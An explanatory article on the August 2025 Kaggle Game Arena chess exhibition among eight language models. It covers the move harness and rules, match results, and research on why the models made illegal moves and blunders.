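# The Kaggle Game Arena chess exhibition of August 2025

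## What the event was and how a language model made a move

The Kaggle Game Arena AI Chess Exhibition Tournament was an online knockout held from 5 to 7 August 2025. Its eight players were language models, which are trained to continue text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers had built them for writing, coding and answering questions, not for chess. Each model received the position as text and replied with its move as text. OpenAI's o3 won all twelve of its games, including four in the final against xAI's Grok 4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came third, according to Chess.com's closing report, *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*.

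Kaggle, the organiser, is a website where data scientists share datasets and code and compete to build the best model for a given problem. It dates from 2010, and Google bought it in 2017 (Virtualization Review, 2025). Its partner was Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had earlier built the Go program AlphaGo and the chess program AlphaZero. According to *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025), Kaggle provided the platform, while DeepMind designed the tournament and the software that connected the models to the board.

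The tournament introduced Game Arena, a public platform where models play games against each other. Google had announced the platform on 4 August, with chess as the first game. The following February, Kelly (2026) announced poker and the social-deduction game Werewolf as the next games in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Google owned the platform, wrote the software and entered two of the eight players. It also published the code, so outsiders could at least check that the software treated every model alike.

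### Why Google tests models with games

Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions with known answers. *Game Arena*, the platform's technical report (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gives as examples MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google's launch announcement, gives two reasons for looking beyond such tests. Models learn from text gathered across the internet, which may include the test questions, so a model can answer correctly from memory without solving the problem. And once the best models score close to 100%, a test hardly distinguishes between them.

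One remedy is to have people, or another language model, judge which of two answers is better. This allows an endless supply of new questions, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that such judges are inconsistent and tend to favour long or flattering answers. A game needs no judge because its rules determine who won. It also becomes a harder test as the models improve, because stronger models are harder opponents.

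The case is weaker on memory than on difficulty. Chess openings are widely published in books and online, so a model can recite the first moves of a famous opening as easily as the answer to a famous question. Memory stops helping only when a game leaves the familiar lines. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues later added a version of the test that starts each game from one of the 20 most popular two-move openings on the chess site Lichess, which at least keeps a model from steering every game into the same few lines.

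Google also claimed that games give a robust signal of "general problem-solving intelligence". Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, was less convinced. He told SiliconANGLE, in *Google’s Kaggle to host AI chess tournament* (2025), that he expected the event to attract plenty of enthusiasts but saw it mostly as entertainment, and he doubted that a chess win would influence which model a company chose for its business.

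### The entrants and how they differ from chess programs

The competing models came from six developers. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* notes that two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are Chinese.

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, o4-mini |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
| xAI | Grok 4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 |
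| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 |

Computers have played chess better than any human for many years, but the programs that do so work differently from language models. Stockfish is a chess engine, a program built only to play chess. It generates the legal moves from the rules, looks many moves ahead along the promising lines, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leads to the best one. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned by playing millions of games against itself. According to Chess.com's preview of the tournament, *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), it beat Stockfish in a 100-game match after four hours of this training. Both programs have the rules built in, so they can choose only legal moves. A language model, however, produces its reply piece by piece without built-in rules of chess, and it can write an illegal move as fluently as a legal one.

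Google wrote that specialised chess programs would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned in his launch post that the models did not yet play very well.

Chess players measure strength by the Elo rating, a number that goes up with wins and down with losses. What counts is the gap between two ratings, because it predicts the score. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting half, is

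1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player with a rating lead of 100 points can expect to score about 64% of the possible game points, rising to about 76% with a lead of 200 and about 91% with a lead of 400. The best engines are rated so far above people that the formula is of little use for games between them. An engine needs an estimated rating of 3,000 to enter the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading contest for such programs, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). A club player rated 1,500 could expect to score about one point in 5,600 games against an opponent rated 3,000. Chess.com's preview put models such as ChatGPT and Gemini at the level of an amateur.

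### From position to move

A language model plays chess through a harness, the software that shows it the position, reads its move from its reply and enforces the rules. The DeepMind paper *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness the "glue" between a model and its task.

The harness describes the position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, a single line of text that records where every piece stands and whose turn it is. After White has opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, to e4, the line is:

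`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq - 0 1`

The long first part describes the board row by row, starting from Black's side. Lowercase letters are black pieces and capitals are white ones (a knight is *n*, because *k* is the king). Digits count empty squares, so `4P3` means four empty squares, a white pawn and three more empty squares. The `b` means it is Black's turn, and `KQkq` means both players may still castle on either side. The dash means no pawn can capture *en passant*, a special pawn capture. The first number at the end counts the turns since the last capture or pawn move, and the second is the number of the current move. The line doesn't list the possible moves, so the reader has to work out from the letters and digits whether, for instance, a bishop's path is clear.

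According to Google DeepMind's *Game Arena*, the public code repository for the harness, the harness keeps the true state of the game in OpenSpiel, a software library that implements the rules of many games. On a model's turn, the harness takes the FEN line from OpenSpiel and builds a prompt, the text that it sends to the model. In the ranking games that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe, the prompt also contained the complete list of moves so far and an instruction to reply with a single move in standard algebraic notation, the shorthand of chess books, in which Nf6 means "knight to f6".

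The model then writes a reply, which can include reasoning about the position and ends with the move in a set form such as "Final Answer: c5". A parser, which is code that searches text for a pattern, extracts the move. It accepts moves with stray characters or a missing check sign, and if a model writes Nd7 when two of its knights could go to d7, the software picks one of them at random. The repository also has a version that uses a second language model to extract the move, for players that don't follow the set form.

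If the move is legal, OpenSpiel plays it and the turn passes to the opponent. If Black instead answers with Bb4 (bishop to b4) in the position above, the move is illegal because Black's own pawn on e7 blocks the bishop, and the board stays as it was. The harness then sends a new request, which includes a notice that the move was invalid but not the reason. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that they leave the reason out on purpose, so that the model has to find the mistake by its own reasoning. A model gets three retries for each move and forfeits the game after a fourth failure, however good its position was. Because the retries are counted separately for each move, a model could fail three times on every turn and still win.

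The published code can do a good deal more than the exhibition used.

| Setting | What the code allows | The exhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the position | FEN, a list of squares and pieces, a board drawn in characters, or an image | Text only |
| List of legal moves | Optional part of the prompt | No |
| Majority vote | Several replies to one prompt; the most frequent move counts | No; retries instead |
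| Reply to an illegal move | The same prompt again, a bare notice, or a notice with the reason | Three retries, most likely with the bare notice |

Most of the right-hand column rests on the rules that Kaggle published before the first round. SiliconANGLE reported on 4 August that models would play by text input, without outside tools such as Stockfish or a list of legal moves, and would forfeit after three failed retries. Pinhata gave the same four attempts after the first day of play. Chessdom quoted Kaggle's later summary of the rules, "no tools, no move validation". This must mean that a model could not test a move before sending it, since the harness tested every move afterwards. The four attempts also rule out the majority-vote mode, in which a model fails at once if its most frequent move is illegal. The evidence for the bare notice and for the list of earlier moves in the prompt is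 less direct, because it comes from the 2026 technical report, which covers games between later models. The other rules in that report match those of August 2025, so the exhibition probably worked the same way in these two respects.

These settings greatly affect the result. Lou and colleagues report that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Game Arena chess. This figure must come from the larger set of ranking games, since the model played only four games in the exhibition. They then had the same model write a small program to check its moves before they reached the game. With that program, it made no illegal moves in any of 145 text games, including chess. Across 16 selected two-player games, it won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. Kaggle's choice to withhold such help was defensible, since it wanted to know what the models could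 do alone, but it made knowledge of the rules a large part of what the tournament measured.

### The format, and whether the games were live

The tournament was a single-elimination bracket, with quarterfinals on the first day, semifinals on the second, and the final and a match for third place on the last. Kaggle seeded the models by their results in its own test games, so the top two seeds could not meet before the final. Each match had four games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

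The published accounts disagree about how many points decided a match. Wind (2025), in the official Chess.com discussion thread, *2025 Kaggle Game Arena Chess Exhibition Tournament*, put it at two, with an extra game at 2-2. Take Take Take, a chess app that was a partner in the broadcast, put it at two and a half on its event page, *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. The second figure makes more sense because two and a half is the lowest score that an opponent can no longer equal in four games, whereas under a two-point rule the score could reach 2-2 only through a draw in the fourth game. In practice, the models played all four games and the one with the higher score advanced. All four quarterfinals ended 4-0, although the winners had settled them after three games.

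A 2-2 tie led to a sudden-death game, known as Armageddon, in which White had to win and Black advanced with a draw. In human games, White usually gets more time to compensate, but this event had no chess clock. The tie-break was used once, in the semifinal that Grok 4 won 3-2 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena* reported.

The exhibition stream showed recorded games with live commentary. Google wrote in its announcement that it had "selected a sample from the matches" for the exhibition, and Wind added that the stream drew on a small, random subset of game runs, sped up to fit each match into two hours. SiliconANGLE reported that a model could take up to 60 minutes over a move, so no two-hour programme could have promised four live games. The use of recordings is probably also why nobody cut a match short once it was decided. Because the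 games were sampled at random, the bracket depended partly on which recordings were chosen. Kaggle built its lasting ranking separately, from a much larger all-play-all, in which every model plays every other many times.

Kaggle hired well-known chess commentators for the event. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster and one of the most popular chess streamers, commented on the games each day on his own channels. Levy Rozman, an international master known on YouTube as GothamChess, published a daily recap. For the last day, Take Take Take had planned to stream the final and a tournament recap with Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and Carlsen commentated on the final with the English grandmaster David Howell. TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* called their commentary derisive. Viewers could read each model's written reasoning about its moves next to the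 board, including what it wrote after the harness rejected a move.

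## The matches, from the quarterfinals to the final

The exhibition came to 33 games: four in each of the eight matches, and one tie-break.

| Round | Winner | Loser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterfinal | o3 | Kimi K2 | 4-0 |
| Quarterfinal | o4-mini | DeepSeek R1 | 4-0 |
| Quarterfinal | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | 4-0 |
| Quarterfinal | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4-0 |
| Semifinal | o3 | o4-mini | 4-0 |
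| Semifinal | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3-2, after a tie-break |
| Third place | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | 3.5-0.5 |
| Final | o3 | Grok 4 | 4-0 |

Excluding the tie-break, Grok 4 finished second with six points from twelve games, although Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nine and a half and finished third. Gemini lost a very close match to Grok and then played o4-mini, a weak opponent, while Grok went on to face o3. Gemini and o3 never met, so the results give little indication of how far apart they were.

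### Day one and the case for Grok 4

Every quarterfinal ended 4-0, so Grok 4's reputation after the first day had to come from how it played. The other winners had not looked convincing. o3 had hardly needed to play, because Kimi K2 forfeited all four games through illegal moves, and no game lasted more than eight moves. Pinhata wrote that DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini began their games like strong players, but after a few good moves they played badly, blundering and misreading the position. o4-mini still gave checkmate twice, which he thought impressive for a model that had such trouble seeing the whole board.

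The quarterfinal between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 was the only one in which more games ended in checkmate than in forfeit. In the first game, both sides played well for nine moves. Then Claude, playing Black, advanced a pawn to g5, which lost the pawn and broke up the shelter around its king. In the fourth game, Gemini built up a material lead of 32 points. Chess players count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, so the lead was worth more than all the pieces a player starts with, excluding pawns. Gemini had two queens but still gave away several pieces before delivering checkmate. Pinhata could not tell how much of Gemini's 4-0 win was due to its strength and how much to Claude's poor play.

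In his view, Grok 4 played the best chess of the day. It seemed to deliberately look for and take undefended pieces, while other models missed such chances. Chess.com chose one of Grok's wins as the game of the day and had the Brazilian grandmaster Rafael Leitão analyse it. Pinhata even wrote that Grok had shown none of the other models' weaknesses, such as failing to see the whole board.

Four games against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave away several pieces without much pressure, were weak evidence for this. At least two of Grok's wins must also have been forfeits, since only the match between Gemini and Claude had a majority of games end in checkmate. Grok had captured pieces that Flash left undefended, but nobody had yet seen how it would play against an opponent that left fewer.

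In a post on X before the final, according to the BBC, xAI founder Elon Musk called Grok's success in the tournament a "side effect" and wrote that xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess". Nobody outside xAI could check that claim. MoneyOval's *How did o3 blank Grok 4-0 in AI chess?* presents the remark as a response to the defeat, but by the BBC's account Grok had won both its matches when Musk made it, and it became an excuse only after Grok lost the final.

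### The semifinals

o3 had no trouble with o4-mini, a smaller model from the same company. The fullest account of the day is Sportsermon's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Chess Exhibition Tournament Semifinals Recap*, an unsigned article that calls the models "chess engines" and needs some caution for that reason. It describes one o3 win in only twelve moves, ending in the sort of checkmate that appears in Puzzle Rush, Chess.com's timed exercise in short tactical puzzles. o4-mini made losing blunders throughout the match.

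Grok 4 came much closer to being eliminated. According to Sportsermon, it played hectically and blundered, and Gemini took an early lead. Grok stayed in the match partly because it followed known opening moves well. In this account, none of the four regular games was a draw, so each model must have won two, with Grok coming from behind to tie the match.

There are two accounts of the tie-break. In Sportsermon's, Gemini blundered its queen in the endgame and Grok won. The other comes from the Grok chatbot. Before the final, Chessdom asked it whether it felt ready to challenge the best chess engines, and printed the reply in *Grok, “Let’s be real”*. The chatbot wrote that the regular games had finished 2.5-2.5 and that it had then drawn the tie-break as Black, which was enough to advance. That score is impossible, because it adds up to five points and there were only four regular games. A chatbot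 also has no memory of games that other copies of the model played, so its answer is only as reliable as the text it drew on.

Chessdom gave the final score as 3-2 in its own news report, and Liberatore (2025), in *OpenAI triumphs over Grok at chess*, also reported that Grok had won a play-off. A win in the fifth game would have made the score 3-2, while a draw would have made it 2.5-2.5 unless the organisers gave Black a full point for advancing. A win is therefore more likely, but the two versions may differ little. Sportsermon mentions that Grok missed some opportunities, and if Grok had failed to finish the game after Gemini lost its queen, a draw with Black would still have put it in the final.

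Grok's narrow win over Gemini gave good reason to doubt its strength but did little to reduce the enthusiasm for it. Levy Rozman called his video about the day "Grok solved chess. It is over", to which Chessdom replied that any chess expert would say it was far from over. Pinhata later wrote, in a passage that the BBC quoted, that Grok had seemed unstoppable until the semifinals and that "the illusion fell through on the last day".

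### The last day: three quick defeats for Grok

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini in the match for third place with three wins and a draw, the only draw of the event known for certain. Sportsermon's *The Rise of OpenAI’s o3 in Kaggle Game Arena Chess Exhibition Tournament* describes close games in which both models struggled at times. Grandmasters draw far more often, usually because neither player makes a mistake big enough to lose. Almost every game in the exhibition contained such a mistake or ended in a forfeit.

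The final was one-sided, but much of the press treated it as a contest between Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The two had co-founded OpenAI, and Liberatore recalls that Musk later started xAI and sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business. Liberatore considered the match more symbolic than technical.

Grok lost a bishop for nothing early in the first game, then began trading pieces, in TechRadar's words, "like it was in a hurry to go home". Each exchange made o3's task easier, because even trades usually help the side that is ahead. A lead of four pieces to three, for example, becomes one to none after three even trades. According to MoneyOval, the game lasted 35 moves.

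The commentators joked about the models' written reasoning. Magnus Carlsen complained that o3 was unprepared, and imitated it considering one move after another before settling on a modest pawn move to d6. He said Grok was just like, "I don't know, d4". David Howell told him, "You basically summed up the two types of chess player out there". Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen grills Elon Musk's Grok 4 as OpenAI’s o3 crushes it* (2025) reported the exchange.

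In the second game Grok tried a "poisoned pawn" idea, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. In the best-known line of that name, part of the Sicilian Defence (1 e4 c5), Black's queen goes deep into White's position to take the pawn on b2. The pawn is "poisoned" because the queen risks being trapped there, but players have analysed the line for decades and know how Black can survive. Grok took the wrong pawn and lost its queen.

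Carlsen's reaction shows that the pawn was the one on a2. "Oh my God. Nooo. Nooo," he said, and blamed the combination of knight g4 and queen a2. The queen had gone one square too far to the side. Take Take Take posted the moment as a "classic Botez Gambit", chess slang for losing the queen by oversight. Carlsen compared Grok to the man in every chess club who has "learned theory and literally nothing else" and then makes the worst blunders. The comparison fits this game well because Grok played a version of a famous line in which the queen takes a pawn on that side of the board, but took the wrong pawn.

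For a while, the third game was Grok's best. ForkLog writes that Grok built a solid position and then began to give away pieces in the middle of the game, and Sportsermon mentions a brief recovery before the defeat. MoneyOval counts 28 moves, the fewest of any game in the final, so the collapse must have been quick.

The match was decided, but the models still had one more game to play. "This is like watching kids' games," Carlsen said, explaining that children at tournaments always play their games out. He also hoped viewers would feel better about their own chess.

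### The game in which both sides lost a queen

The fourth game, in which o3 had White and Grok had Black, was the strangest of the final. McShane (2025) gives its first 22 moves in *LLM chess*, his column for *The Spectator*. He does not number the game, but the lost queen and the 54-move length match ForkLog's and MoneyOval's reports of game four.

The models opened with the Najdorf Variation, one of the most heavily analysed branches of the Sicilian Defence, and for ten moves they followed a main line that grandmasters have played many times. McShane notes that almost all the exhibition games began with the Sicilian, presumably because people write about it so much.

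In chess notation, the letters *a* to *h* name the columns from White's left to right, and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from White's side. An *x* marks a capture and a plus sign marks check. The trouble started when o3 left the known opening moves. With 11 e5, it advanced its central pawn from e4, opening a long diagonal where White's queen stood on f3 and its rook on h1. Grok replied 11...Bb7, placing a bishop on that diagonal. This is a skewer, because if the attacked queen moves off the diagonal, the bishop can take the rook behind it.

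o3's answer was 12 Bg2, which McShane marks with two question marks, the sign for a serious blunder. The move has a certain superficial logic. The bishop on g2 protects the queen and also shields the rook. But protecting a queen from a bishop is no use, because the opponent will gladly give up three points to win nine. Grok took the queen, o3 recaptured with its bishop, and White was six points behind.

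A player rated 1,500 would expect to win from there with Black. Grok's next move was sensible too. White's bishop now attacked the rook on a8 along the same diagonal and White's pawn attacked a knight, and Grok dealt with both threats by moving the knight to d5, in the bishop's way. After exchanges of knights and of bishops, o3 played 16 exd6+. The position was now as follows, with the letters as in FEN and dots for empty squares:

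```
8  r . . . . . . r
7  . . q n k p p p
6  p . . P . . . .
5  . p . p . . . .
4  . . . N . P P .
3  . . . . . B . .
2  P P P . . . . P
1  . . K R . . . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

White's pawn on d6 checked the king on e7 and attacked the queen on c7. Black had to take the pawn with the king or the queen, or the pawn would take the queen. Grok took with the queen, a move McShane also gives two question marks. White's knight then jumped from d4 to f5 with a fork, attacking both the king on e7 and the queen on d6. The king had to move, and Grok lost its queen. If Grok had taken with the king, its queen would have stayed on c7, where a knight on f5 could not attack it.

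Grok moved its king to e6 so that it could at least recapture the knight, which left the two sides level. White's rook on d1 then took the pawn on d5 with check, protected by the bishop on f3. McShane preferred to bring the other rook to e1. Over the next two moves o3 traded a rook and a bishop for a rook and a knight, an even exchange in points, and reached an ending with one rook on each side.

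| Position | White (o3) | Black (Grok 4) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 13 Bxf3 | 2 rooks, 2 bishops, 2 knights, 7 pawns | queen, 2 rooks, bishop, 2 knights, 7 pawns | 29-35 |
| After 18...Kxd6 | 2 rooks, bishop, 6 pawns | 2 rooks, knight, 6 pawns | 19-19 |
| After 21...Rxa8 | rook, 6 pawns | rook, 5 pawns | 11-10 |

Nine moves after throwing away its queen, o3 was a pawn ahead in a rook ending. An extra pawn in such an ending is often not enough to win against good defence. McShane leaves out the rest of the game, which took another 32 moves.

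McShane writes that Black resigned at move 54, while MoneyOval reports that all four games of the final ended in checkmate. MoneyOval is probably right about this, though it is careless elsewhere (it mentions errors under time pressure, but the event had no chess clock). Kaggle's published rules did not mention resignation, and a model that wrote "I resign" would most likely have received another request for a move. McShane may have seen 1-0 in the game record, with no reason given, and taken it for a resignation, although a forfeit would have been recorded the same way.

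The printed moves also show that o3, the winner, blundered its queen in the fourth game, and it would probably have lost against a steadier opponent. This contradicts some accounts of its play. Hikaru Nakamura said on his stream of the final, "Grok made so many mistakes in these games, but OpenAI did not," and TechRadar wrote that o3 "didn't blunder pieces". MoneyOval gives o3 a move accuracy of 90.8% and Grok 80.2%. Such scores compare a player's moves with an engine's choices and average the results over many moves, so losing a queen once can have little effect on them.

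Carlsen called o3 "fairly ruthless in conversions", meaning that once it had an advantage it went on to win, and said it looked like a chess player. He said Grok merely made "chess-related moves" at the wrong time. The fourth game supports his point about conversion. Grok was up a queen for a bishop but kept its advantage for only five moves, and o3 won after going a pawn up.

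## Illegal moves and blunders: what went wrong and why

A model could lose a game by misreading where the pieces were, making an illegal move, or playing a legal move that lost material. The harness stopped only the illegal moves.

Kimi K2 made both kinds of illegal move in its four forfeits against o3, all within eight moves. The notes it wrote with its moves partly explain why. In the second game, as Pinhata shows, the notes had several pieces on the wrong squares. At other times the notes had the pieces in the right places, but Kimi tried to move them in ways they cannot move. Kimi found good moves easily while the game followed a known opening, but failed soon after the game left it.

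The FEN line is easy to misread. In the row `r1bqkb1r`, the first `1` is the empty square that a knight has left. A model that skips it places the bishop, queen and king one square too far to the left, and may then try to move a bishop from a square that doesn't have one. Nobody has shown that Kimi made this mistake, but any model that reads FEN has to count these empty squares correctly before it can choose a move based on the position.

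The clearest example of legal blunders came in Gemini 2.5 Pro's fourth game against Claude Opus 4, when Gemini gave away pieces while it had two queens. It could make these blunders without losing because it was 32 points ahead. Grok 4 had no such lead in the final, where, according to the BBC, it repeatedly lost its queen.

Illegal moves and blunders can have the same cause. A model that is wrong about where an enemy bishop is may try to capture it on the wrong square, which is illegal, or leave its queen where the bishop can take it, which is legal but a blunder. Pinhata thought the illegal moves often resulted from trouble seeing the whole board and understanding how the pieces interact.

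### How many games ended in forfeit

No published account lists how every game ended, but Pinhata's report gives partial information about the first day. Kimi forfeited four games. o4-mini checkmated DeepSeek R1 twice, so its other two wins must have been forfeits. The match between Gemini and Claude was the only one with more checkmates than forfeits.

| Quarterfinal | Forfeits | Checkmates |
|---|---|---|
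| o3 v Kimi K2 | 4 | 0 |
| o4-mini v DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro v Claude Opus 4 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Grok 4 v Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| All 16 games | 8 to 11 | 5 to 8 |

At least half of the first day's games therefore ended in forfeit. McShane wrote that a majority of games in the whole event ended in checkmate, which means at least 17 of the 33. One game was a draw, so there were between 8 and 15 forfeits, with no more than 7 in the 17 games after the first day. Forfeits became less common because the quarterfinals had eliminated Kimi and three other models, and the four that remained broke the rules less often.

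### Why the retries did not save Kimi K2

Four attempts at each move should have been plenty. ChessBenchLLM, a public rating list for language models, gives the share of moves that were legal at the first attempt. In its table of November 2026, Kimi K2 has 81.5% over 289 games. If every attempt had the same chance of failure, independently of the others, the probability of four failures in a row would be

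0.185⁴ ≈ 0.00117,

or about once in 850 moves. Kimi would then forfeit within eight moves in fewer than 1% of its games, and would do so in all four games of a match about once in 130 million matches.

If Kimi instead never recovered from an illegal move, one illegal first attempt would always lead to a forfeit. The probability of eight legal first attempts in a row is 0.815⁸, or about 19%, so Kimi would forfeit within eight moves in about 81% of its games. It would do so in all four games in about 42% of its matches. The real match looks much more like this scenario than the previous one.

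The numbers are only illustrative, because ChessBenchLLM uses a different harness. Some games in its log ended in forfeits after only two or three illegal moves, including a loss by Kimi K2 at move seven. Kimi may also have failed more often than usual in the positions it reached against o3. But even if half of all attempts had failed, four forfeits would have occurred in fewer than 3% of matches, assuming the attempts were independent.

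Kimi most likely kept repeating its mistake. Each retry gave it the same position, probably without the reason for the rejection, so it had little basis for interpreting the position differently.

The same problem would explain why illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Game Arena chess, according to Lou and colleagues. ChessBenchLLM gives two legal-move rates for Flash, and the lower one is 83.8%, from only three games. Even at that rate, if failures were independent, Flash would fail four times in a row only about once in 1,450 moves. Forfeits would then be rare and could hardly account for most of its losses.

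### Good openings, then collapse

Models at the event often opened soundly and then collapsed, from Kimi's games to the fourth game of the final. McShane suggests that the models had probably taken in a great deal of chess notation from the millions of games available online, so they could repeat the opening from memory but had to work out the later moves.

If he is right, mistakes should start when a game leaves familiar lines, whether that happens on move four or move twenty. Illegal moves should also become more common then, even though the rules are the same in every position. His explanation would be less likely if models played just as well in unfamiliar positions as in well-known ones, or if their errors depended only on how long the game had lasted. A simpler possible explanation is that few opening moves lose a piece at once, because the two sides' pieces have barely come into contact.

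Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested the idea directly. They gave several models 1,500 positions, in three groups of 500:

- familiar positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games;
- positions that arise after ten random moves by each side and do not occur in the database;
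- positions with both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

The models were three generations of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and newer models from Google and Anthropic. As the positions became less familiar, all of them played worse and made illegal moves much more often. In the third group of positions, the models that did little or no reasoning before answering chose moves no better than random legal ones. More reasoning helped, but each additional word helped less in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones.

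This is good evidence for McShane's explanation, although the random positions may also be harder. For example, a king on a random square is more likely to be in check, which makes most of the usual moves illegal. The middle group is closer to the exhibition games, where the models left known lines by playing odd moves.

Game length can't fully explain the failures, because Kimi failed within eight moves. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher found a simple four-move sequence after which GPT-5 played an illegal move. He reports that he had done the same to o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, three of the exhibition's entrants. He calls it a very specific example, and it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

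Memory can do more than supply openings. ChessBenchLLM also lists GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. Over 118 games, 99.6% of its moves were legal at the first attempt. Most of those games must have left published play long before they ended, so the model cannot have copied its moves from a stored game. It must have learned patterns in game records and applied them to new positions.

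### Rules, instructions and the choice of a move

The models that forfeited games mostly knew the rules. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) gave models a position and the name of a square, and asked which piece stood there and where it could legally go. Across 200 questions, DeepSeek R1 always named the right piece. Of the moves it listed, 99.2% were legal, and it found 98.4% of all the legal ones. The study then asked models to choose a move in each of 1,000 positions from real games, once with a list of the legal moves and once without, and counted a choice as good if Stockfish ranked it in the top three.

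| Model | Right piece | Legal choice, no list | Legal choice, with list | Top-three choice, no list | Top-three choice, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.0% | 99.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.5% | 99.4% | 40.5% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 23.7% | 32.7% |

Without the list, R1 chose an illegal move in more than one position in six, although it could say almost perfectly where any single piece could go. It is easier to answer a question about one piece than to keep track of the whole board while looking for a good move. Nor was the form of the answer the problem, since R1 made no illegal choices at all once it had the list. (A few of its other replies may have run into the limit on length, because a model without a list has more to work out.)

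Giving Gemini a list of legal moves almost eliminated its illegal choices, but its share of good moves fell slightly. If Kaggle had provided such a list in the exhibition, the models would have forfeited far fewer games but probably lost their queens about as often.

In another part of the experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the FEN line with the moves played so far, so the models had to keep track of the board themselves, as in blindfold chess. Without a list of legal moves, R1's share of legal choices fell from 82.5% to 44.6%, and o3's from 98.0% to 86.9%. Models that answered without long reasoning did better. DeepSeek-V3, for example, rose from 64.5% to 78.5%. Liu and colleagues found that these models mostly continued from the last move without rebuilding the position. This fits the memory explanation, because books and websites usually record games as lists of moves and seldom as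 FEN lines.

In AutoHarness, Lou and colleagues also separated knowing the rules from applying them by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own move checker. The model writes one function that proposes moves and another that tests them. The researchers run the code in the game, collect up to five failures, and return them to the model with the error messages so it can improve the code. Chess took 64 rounds of revision, while the average game took 14.5. The finished program made no illegal moves in ten test runs of 1,000 steps each.

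Flash could therefore write code for the rules it kept breaking in play. The code needed dozens of corrections, so it doesn't prove that Flash knew every rule from the start. Once correct, the code applied the rules the same way to every position, which the model alone did not do.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well over 50 models follow instructions over a whole game. Each model played 30 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On each turn, a model could request the board or the legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it gave three invalid replies in a row or took more than ten steps over one move. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw.

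The results depended mainly on whether a model was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The 15 reasoning models in the main comparison won 45% of their games on average and lost 24% by failing to follow the instructions. The 29 other models won under 1% and lost 72% in this way. The random player checkmated these non-reasoning models in only 3% of games, so they rarely lost through bad chess.

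These models could ask for a list of legal moves at any time, so the 72% cannot be mainly due to ignorance of the rules. Many of them could not keep up the routine of requests and replies for a whole game. When the researchers supplied the board and the legal moves automatically, so that o4-mini, a reasoning model, only had to make a move, its score rose by more than 20 percentage points. Kaggle's harness asked for a single reply with a move at the end, so this weakness probably mattered less in the exhibition. The drop in scores when Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues took away the list of legal moves is closer to what happened at Kaggle. o4-mini lost about 10 points and Grok 3 Mini almost 30, both at their lowest reasoning setting.

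The models still chose poor moves after the other problems were solved. Liu and colleagues also gave them 1,008 Lichess puzzles with the legal moves listed, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. o3 solved 56%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14% and DeepSeek R1 8%. Of the easiest puzzles, o3 solved 98% but Gemini only 37%. A model that misses such simple chances will also overlook its opponent's, which is how a player with two queens ends up giving pieces away. Over whole games, no model in the study beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs.

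o3's puzzle results are hard to explain by memory of openings, since puzzles usually come from later in the game. The puzzles are public, so o3 may have seen some of them in training, but the other models presumably had the same opportunity.

### Illegal moves by late 2026

The best models now rarely make illegal moves, provided that they reason before they answer. The figures below are from ChessBenchLLM's November 2026 table, which does not include Grok 4. "Medium" and "high" are settings for how much a model reasons.

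| Model | Legal at first attempt | Games |
|---|---|---|
| **Exhibition entrants** | | |
| o3 | 99.2% | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4, no reasoning | 95.2% | 202 |
| o4-mini, high | 93.6% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 48 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | 289 |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 version | 80.0% | 5 |
| **Models of 2026** | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | 99.8% | 36 |
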